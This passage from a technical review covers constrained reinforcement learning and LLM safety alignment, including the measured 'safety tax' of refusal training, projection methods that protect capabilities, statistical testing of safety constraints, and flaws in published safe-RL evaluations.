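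Later work keeps the same structure. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) returns to updating the multiplier during training but uses preference data directly. It proves that its objective has the same optimal solutions as a modified form of Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also reduces the problem to a search over a single multiplier when there is one safety constraint, but it applies the reweighting when the model generates a response.

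*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on four of the paper's seven safety benchmarks.

| Training added | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
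| None | 1.4 | 7.5 | 34.2 | 3.8 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 37.4 | 57.3 | 89.1 | 27.7 |
| DPO, safety only | 0.1 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| DPO, mixed | 3.8 | 15.6 | 23.3 | 5.2 |
| Safe RLHF | 14.4 | 41.3 | 44.8 | 13.7 |
| MoCAN | 1.1 | 6.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| PeCAN | 0.4 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 3.5 |

Training for helpfulness alone undid much of the earlier safety training. Safe RLHF also left the model less safe than before on all seven benchmarks, despite its safety constraint. PeCAN and MoCAN did much better, but safety scores alone can't show which method came closest to the joint optimum, since a model that refuses everything would get the best safety scores.

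### Why a trained network departs from the formula

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training it to refuse dangerous questions can also affect how it solves equations. Huang, Li and colleagues note that their final training step approximates the optimal policy only if there is enough preference data and the network can represent every policy.

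Samples also miss rare responses. If the reference model gives an unsafe response once in a thousand attempts, 128 samples will include no unsafe response 88% of the time. The scores also have errors, which the exponential can magnify. Wachi, Tran and colleagues' bounds on the loss of value and the safety violation both grow exponentially with the estimation error times 2/β. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 multiplies the relevant term by 7.4, and an error of 0.2 by 55. An error in a safety score is also scaled by that score's multiplier, which can rise as the developer adds constraints.

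Many developers also don't train on this objective. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, usually with no penalty for changing its behavior elsewhere.

### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how supervised fine-tuning affects reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-instruct, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable refusals. One dataset, DirectRefusal, uses the same short sentence declining to answer as every chain of thought, while the other, SafeChain, has long reasoning before each refusal.

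The first three columns give accuracy on competition math (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of math problems (MATH500). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
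| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Each stage weakened what the previous one had achieved. Reasoning training raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful score but lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points. Nearly half of that average loss comes from AIME24, where accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

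Two other reasoning models built from the same base gave less uniform results. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1.0 point on GPQA, but its harmful score fell only from 50.7 to 42.1. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points and became no safer, with harmful scores of 29.5 before and 30.5 after, which counts against the idea of a trade-off between capability and safety.

Huang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable in this sequence of training stages. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to safety training by reinforcement learning. The safety data also contained no ordinary questions, so that stage did not train the model to keep reasoning about them. The SafeChain paper had reported the opposite result, that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

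*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the safety tax to a mismatch between the trained model's own way of responding and the safety examples, which usually come from another model or from people. Rewriting the examples to suit the model reduced the loss. This explanation could account for the DeepSeek model's small loss, because SafeChain's examples came from a related model. It also fits the reweighting formula, which only shifts probability among responses the model already gives.

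*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, using a prompt that steers it toward refusing. This made Qwen3-0.6B safer than a standard reinforcement learning method did, with comparable reasoning performance. The model has only 0.6 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compares 32 models, supports part of the earlier finding. It reports that later training stages and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can systematically weaken safety. But the three safest models were all reasoning models, so a model can evidently be both safe and strong at reasoning.

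*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and aims to improve safety without reducing general capability. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from its level before safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop. The tax therefore doesn't measure how far the model falls short of the joint optimum.

### Keeping safety updates away from capabilities

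Another approach is to remove the part of each safety update that would affect existing abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, call their version orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's error on several small datasets, each covering a general ability such as coding or reasoning.
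2. Find the subspace that these gradients span.
3. Subtract from each safety gradient the part that lies in this subspace, and update the weights with the rest.
4. Recompute the subspace at regular intervals, because the gradients change during training.

As with the projection for ranked objectives, this protects the general abilities only for very small steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues claim no more than that, and say that interference between gradients is just one cause of lost capability. In their tests of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, OGPSA raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages cover both safety and general benchmarks, so a gain doesn't rule out the loss of some abilities. A plain average would show a gain of 37% if four safety scores doubled and six general scores each fell by 5%.

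Niu and colleagues' method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), aims to preserve each layer's outputs on general text. They run general text through the original model and record the inputs K to each layer. If a change Δ to the layer's weights satisfies ΔK = 0, the layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same. For example, if all the recorded inputs point along (1, 0), the update may change only how the layer responds to the direction (0, 1). They compute the allowed directions once, before training, and project every safety gradient onto them.

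Real inputs rarely leave a direction entirely unused, so Niu and colleagues also allow changes along directions that the inputs barely use, which makes the protection approximate. Even the exact version guarantees only that the model behaves the same on the recorded text and on combinations of recorded inputs. The broader claim that NSPO preserves the model's core abilities therefore rests on benchmarks. They report almost no decline on seven benchmarks covering math, coding and following instructions, while using only 40% of a public safety dataset.

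They also drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because it can pull the model back toward unsafe behavior. Without this penalty, the reweighting formula no longer describes the solution, and only the projection limits how much the model changes on prompts unlike the recorded text.

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a null-space projection, but to restrict changes to the model's internal activations. Its claim to preserve general knowledge likewise rests on overall performance in tests, as do the no-loss claims for *SAVeR$^2$* and *ThinkSafe*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies reduced the tax but still left a slight loss.

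Projection also reverses the usual roles of task and constraint by holding capability fixed and improving safety as far as the remaining directions allow. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the model meets any particular safety limit. If the whole safety gradient lies in the protected subspace, the update is zero.

A developer might protect earlier safety rules the same way, by adding their gradients to the protected subspace. This would keep a later round from undoing them, at least for small steps, but it can make the new rule impossible to meet. In the medicine example, holding brand recommendations at exactly 15% would leave at most 85% for referrals to a pharmacist, short of the required 90%. The actual brand rule allows the share to fall below 15%, which the joint optimum requires.

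### Training on constraints together or in sequence

In theory, both approaches can reach the same optimum. Wachi, Tran and colleagues compared their stepwise method with Safe RLHF, using the same Alpaca-7B starting model and preference data. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Training with DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The safety stage greatly improved safety and slightly reduced helpfulness.

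The two approaches also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show that sequential training is better in itself. The choice of algorithm mattered, since results were significantly worse when Wachi, Tran and colleagues replaced DPO with another preference method in the safety stage.

Training for helpfulness first and training for safety first gave broadly similar models, with a noticeable gap at one setting. The researchers suggest that the gap may come from limits of the network or incomplete optimization. But they also used a first-stage penalty of 0.1 when helpfulness came first and 0.01 when safety came first, so the experiment is only a loose test of whether order matters.

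The stepwise method still needs the right safety multiplier, and trying many values means training many models. To avoid this, Wachi, Tran and colleagues train one model with a deliberately high multiplier and average its weights with those of the helpful model. By the formula, a weighted geometric mean of the two models' response probabilities would be exactly the optimal policy for an intermediate multiplier. Averaging the weights only approximates this, but in their tests it worked better than averaging a helpfulness-only model with a safety-only one.

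In Niu and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, 15.6% of harmful requests succeeded after mixed DPO training, compared with 5.7% after safety-only training. That comparison doesn't settle the question either, because the mixed model also had to learn helpfulness. A fair test would train the same model on the same data with the same algorithm, once with all the constraints together and once in sequence, and compare safety and capability at matching multipliers.

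## Testing whether the policy is still optimal and safe

After adding a constraint, the designer needs to know whether the policy meets every constraint and how far its value falls short of the joint optimum. The following procedure tests both:

1. Before training, fix the test episodes, the tolerances and the rule for choosing the final network.
2. Test the finished policy on every constraint added so far.
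3. If the model allows it, use multipliers to bound the loss of value.
4. Compare the policy with one trained on all the constraints together for the same total budget.
5. Add the constraints again in other orders.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the result for each.

Step 2 includes the old constraints because adding a new one can make the policy violate them. In the three-route problem, freezing the market charge at 2 kept the robot within the new hospital budget but put it over the market budget. The test should also run the policy exactly as it will run after deployment, with the same filter and the same randomness. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) reports that several safe learning algorithms met their constraints better or worse in evaluation than in training.

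### How many episodes a safety test needs

Suppose a city lets a robot fail on at most 10% of deliveries. The designer runs n independent test deliveries and observes a failure rate p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true rate p is much higher:

P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the right side must be 0.05, so n = ln(20) / (2t²). With a margin t of 0.01, the designer needs about 15,000 deliveries, and the policy passes if it fails on at most 9% of them.

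If each of ten constraints is tested with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 50%. To keep that overall chance to 5%, the designer allows each test a 0.5% chance of error, so n = ln(200) / (2t²), or about 26,500 deliveries. All ten tests can use the same deliveries.

Testing a cost budget can take more episodes because a single episode can incur a large cost. If the cost per episode ranges from 0 to R, the number of episodes required grows with R². Suppose a robot runs for 1,000 steps per episode and incurs a cost of 1 on each step where it exceeds a speed limit. It takes about 60,000 episodes to show that the robot's average cost is at most 5 above the estimate. Many published evaluations use 100 or 200 episodes.

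For rare failures, a simpler test needs far less data. If the true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of 299 deliveries without a failure would be below 5%. A robot that completes 299 deliveries without failing therefore meets a 1% limit with 95% confidence. An avoidance constraint requires a failure rate of exactly zero, which testing cannot establish however many deliveries are run, so it needs a proof.

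*SMC-ES* (2026) guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the probability of the policy violating a constraint or earning less than a stated minimum reward is at most ε. The designer then knows a minimum reward that the policy will usually earn, but not how much more another safe policy could earn.

### Reusing the test episodes

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the designer chose the policy without any information from the test episodes. This assumption fails once one test result influences the next version of the policy. In the extreme case, a policy could memorize the test scenarios and fail everywhere else. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeatedly using the same test data can easily lead to this kind of overfitting.

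Collecting new episodes for each round avoids the problem. If the designer adds ten constraints one at a time and each time tests all those added so far, there are 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 tests. Keeping the total chance of error at 5% takes about 35,000 new episodes per round, or 350,000 in all. That may be practical in a simulator, but not on a real robot or when people have to label a language model's answers.

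The alternative is to limit what the designer learns from each test. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies tests that reveal only whether a new version passed. A pass and a fail can lead to different next versions, so T rounds allow at most 2ᵀ − 1 versions, or 1,023 for ten rounds. The designer trains only ten of them, but a correction that covers all 1,023 is valid whatever the results are.

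Testing each possible version on the constraints in force at that point takes 9,217 tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single set of about 60,600 episodes is enough for all of them, far fewer than 350,000, but the designer can't find out which constraint a rejected policy broke. Repairing the policy and testing it again counts as another round and requires nearly 4,000 more episodes.

This correction is stricter than necessary when most versions are good or similar to each other. Feng and colleagues therefore pass each approved version's error allowance on to later tests and account for the similarity between versions. In their experiments, this method approved substantially more of the good versions while still controlling the error rate. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) reduces the amount of labeling needed by labeling only the examples on which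 two models differ.

### Algorithms that can return no policy

Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in a 2017 preprint, make the safety test part of training. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, the user sets a limit, such as a 5% probability of harm, and the algorithm returns a solution only if there is enough evidence that the solution meets it. A typical version uses part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) states the problem for several constraints, each with its own confidence level.

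The designer then needs something else to run. The 2017 preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* suggests going back to an existing solution, but does not assume that this solution meets the constraints. If the designer adds constraints one at a time, the previous policy still meets the old constraints but may break the new one. If the new constraint is a legal requirement, the robot may have to stop operating.

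The guarantee covers only safety, so an algorithm that never returns a policy also satisfies it, as noted in the preprint. Even a good algorithm has to keep its policy some distance below each limit to pass the test, and the multipliers give the resulting loss of value. In the three-route problem, with 1,000 test deliveries and 95% confidence for both budgets, the margin is 0.043. The robot may therefore cross the market on at most 45.7% of the test deliveries and pass the hospital on at most 15.7%. A policy with exactly these shares has a value of 7.37 instead of 7.8, and a policy would have to stay even further below the limits to pass the test reliably. With 100,000 deliveries, the loss from the margin falls from 0.43 to 0.04.

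### Bounding the loss without knowing the optimum

For any nonnegative multipliers, the best value of the combined objective is an upper bound on the joint optimum. The designer can subtract the policy's value from this bound to find the most value the policy could be losing.

Suppose the robot takes A on 40% of deliveries, B on 20% and C on 40%. This policy meets both budgets and has a value of 7.2. The old multipliers (2, 0) give a bound of 9, so the loss is at most 1.8. The multipliers (6, 4) give a bound of 7.8, so the loss is at most 0.6. The old multipliers' bound is valid but too loose to show whether the gap comes from the policy or the multipliers.

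The bound is valid only if the designer finds the true maximum of the combined objective. Suppose the designer trains a network under the charges (2, 0), but it learns poorly and takes C on half of its deliveries. It earns 6 after charges, and adding the refund of 1 gives 7. This is below the joint optimum of 7.8, so it isn't an upper bound, and the policy worth 7.2 would appear better than optimal.

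Paternain and colleagues assume that training gets within some δ of the maximum. Adding δ would make the bound valid again, but the designer usually can't measure δ without knowing the maximum. Even with perfect training, the bound covers only policies that the network can represent. In their grid experiment, they could find the true maximum because a shortest-path algorithm solves the problem when the penalties are fixed.

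An imperfect estimate of the dual values v(s) can still give a valid bound. If the estimate violates the dual program's inequalities by at most ε anywhere, raising every v(s) by ε / (1 − γ) corrects it. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this raises the bound by 1. However, the designer has to check the inequalities for every state and action, not just a sample.

### Comparing with a jointly trained policy

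If no valid bound is available, the designer can train a second policy on all the constraints from the start to compare with the first. Both policies need the same total budget, including any tuning and the training of filters. For example, if the original task took a million steps and each of five constraints took another 200,000, the jointly trained policy should get two million steps. Which policy ranks higher may depend on the size of that budget, since *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms can change with the length of training.

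If the jointly trained policy meets every constraint and has a higher value, the one-at-a-time policy is suboptimal by at least the difference. The designer learns much less if the jointly trained policy has a lower value, because joint training may have fallen far short of the joint optimum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) describes environments where policies trained on the full reward got stuck satisfying the constraints without learning the task. Policies that learned the task first, with the constraints added later, did both.

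Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, made a similar comparison on the hardest versions of several simulated tasks. They trained some policies under a cost limit from the start and others under the limit only for the second half of the steps. Starting without the limit helped on a walking task, where training under it from the start made the policies too cautious. It did not help on a task that involved driving to goals. On a reaching task with a robot arm, all but one of the methods exceeded the limit after it was introduced.

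A designer can also test for optimality by adding the constraints in a different order. If two orders produce safe policies with different values, the worse policy is not optimal. If the values are the same, both policies may still be suboptimal, as with the school and clinic rules. Ten constraints have about 3.6 million orders, so a designer can try only a few, such as the original order, its reverse and some random ones.

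### Random seeds and the choice of network

Thousands of test episodes can measure one trained network's performance precisely, but they don't show how well the same method would do in another training run. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on eight tasks. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three seeds can also give similar results by chance, and on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

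Unequal tuning can also reverse a ranking. On a block-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader.

Reporting the best test score among many versions of a network saved during training also biases the results. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, the best of about 20 versions scored 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher than the average of the last five, depending on the method. Part of this difference comes from a real decline in performance late in training. *CuraEval* (2026) tested a way of selecting demonstrations for a robot that seemed to raise its success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When the paper tested the final networks instead, with more trials and a common seed, the success rate was 80.5% without the selection and 79.5% with it.

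*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a better procedure. It trains each method with ten seeds, uses ten episodes at a time to choose one network per seed, and then tests that network on 1,000 episodes. It also reports the lowest safety rate of any seed and the largest violation in any episode.

### Flaws in published evaluations

An average cost within the limit can hide very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in ten others. Its average is 10, well within a budget of 25. They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget on average. CPO met the budget on one task with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. Stricter constraints reduced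 the reward to almost nothing without bringing these episodes within the budget. On some running tasks, by contrast, several methods controlled the worst episodes and kept a high reward. (Each estimate uses only the worst ten of 100 episodes, so it is fairly rough.)

A new method can also look good because the methods it is compared with exceed the cost budget. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gave two standard constrained algorithms the same number of training steps as its own method. Both met the budget on one robot, but on two others their final cost exceeded it by up to 19 times. Software errors can have a similar effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about code that accidentally rescales the costs along with the rewards, which in effect changes the budget.

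A policy may have already seen its test scenarios during training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes this error in evaluations with MetaDrive, a driving simulator that picks each scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios and taking the remainder. With 100 scenarios, the test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 became scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. The paper tries to correct this by raising the number of scenarios to 10,000, but the same formula still turns those seeds into scenarios 0 to 19. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) later acknowledges that all of its MetaDrive test scenarios come from the training pool.

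*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports further problems in the same kind of setup. The simulator changed the traffic at every reset, so two policies tested on the same scenario could face different cars. Replays of recorded runs matched exactly on the original type of hardware but never on the other types tested. In nine racing runs, a bonus added for training made up more than 99% of the logged reward, so the logged reward barely measured performance on the task.

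The same network can get very different scores under different evaluation protocols. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested a planning model's published weights under two protocols from the model's creators. The model succeeded in 84% of trials with the settings in their released code and in 14% with those in their paper's appendix. To find out whether a new constraint lowered performance, a designer therefore has to retest the old policy under the protocol used for the new one.
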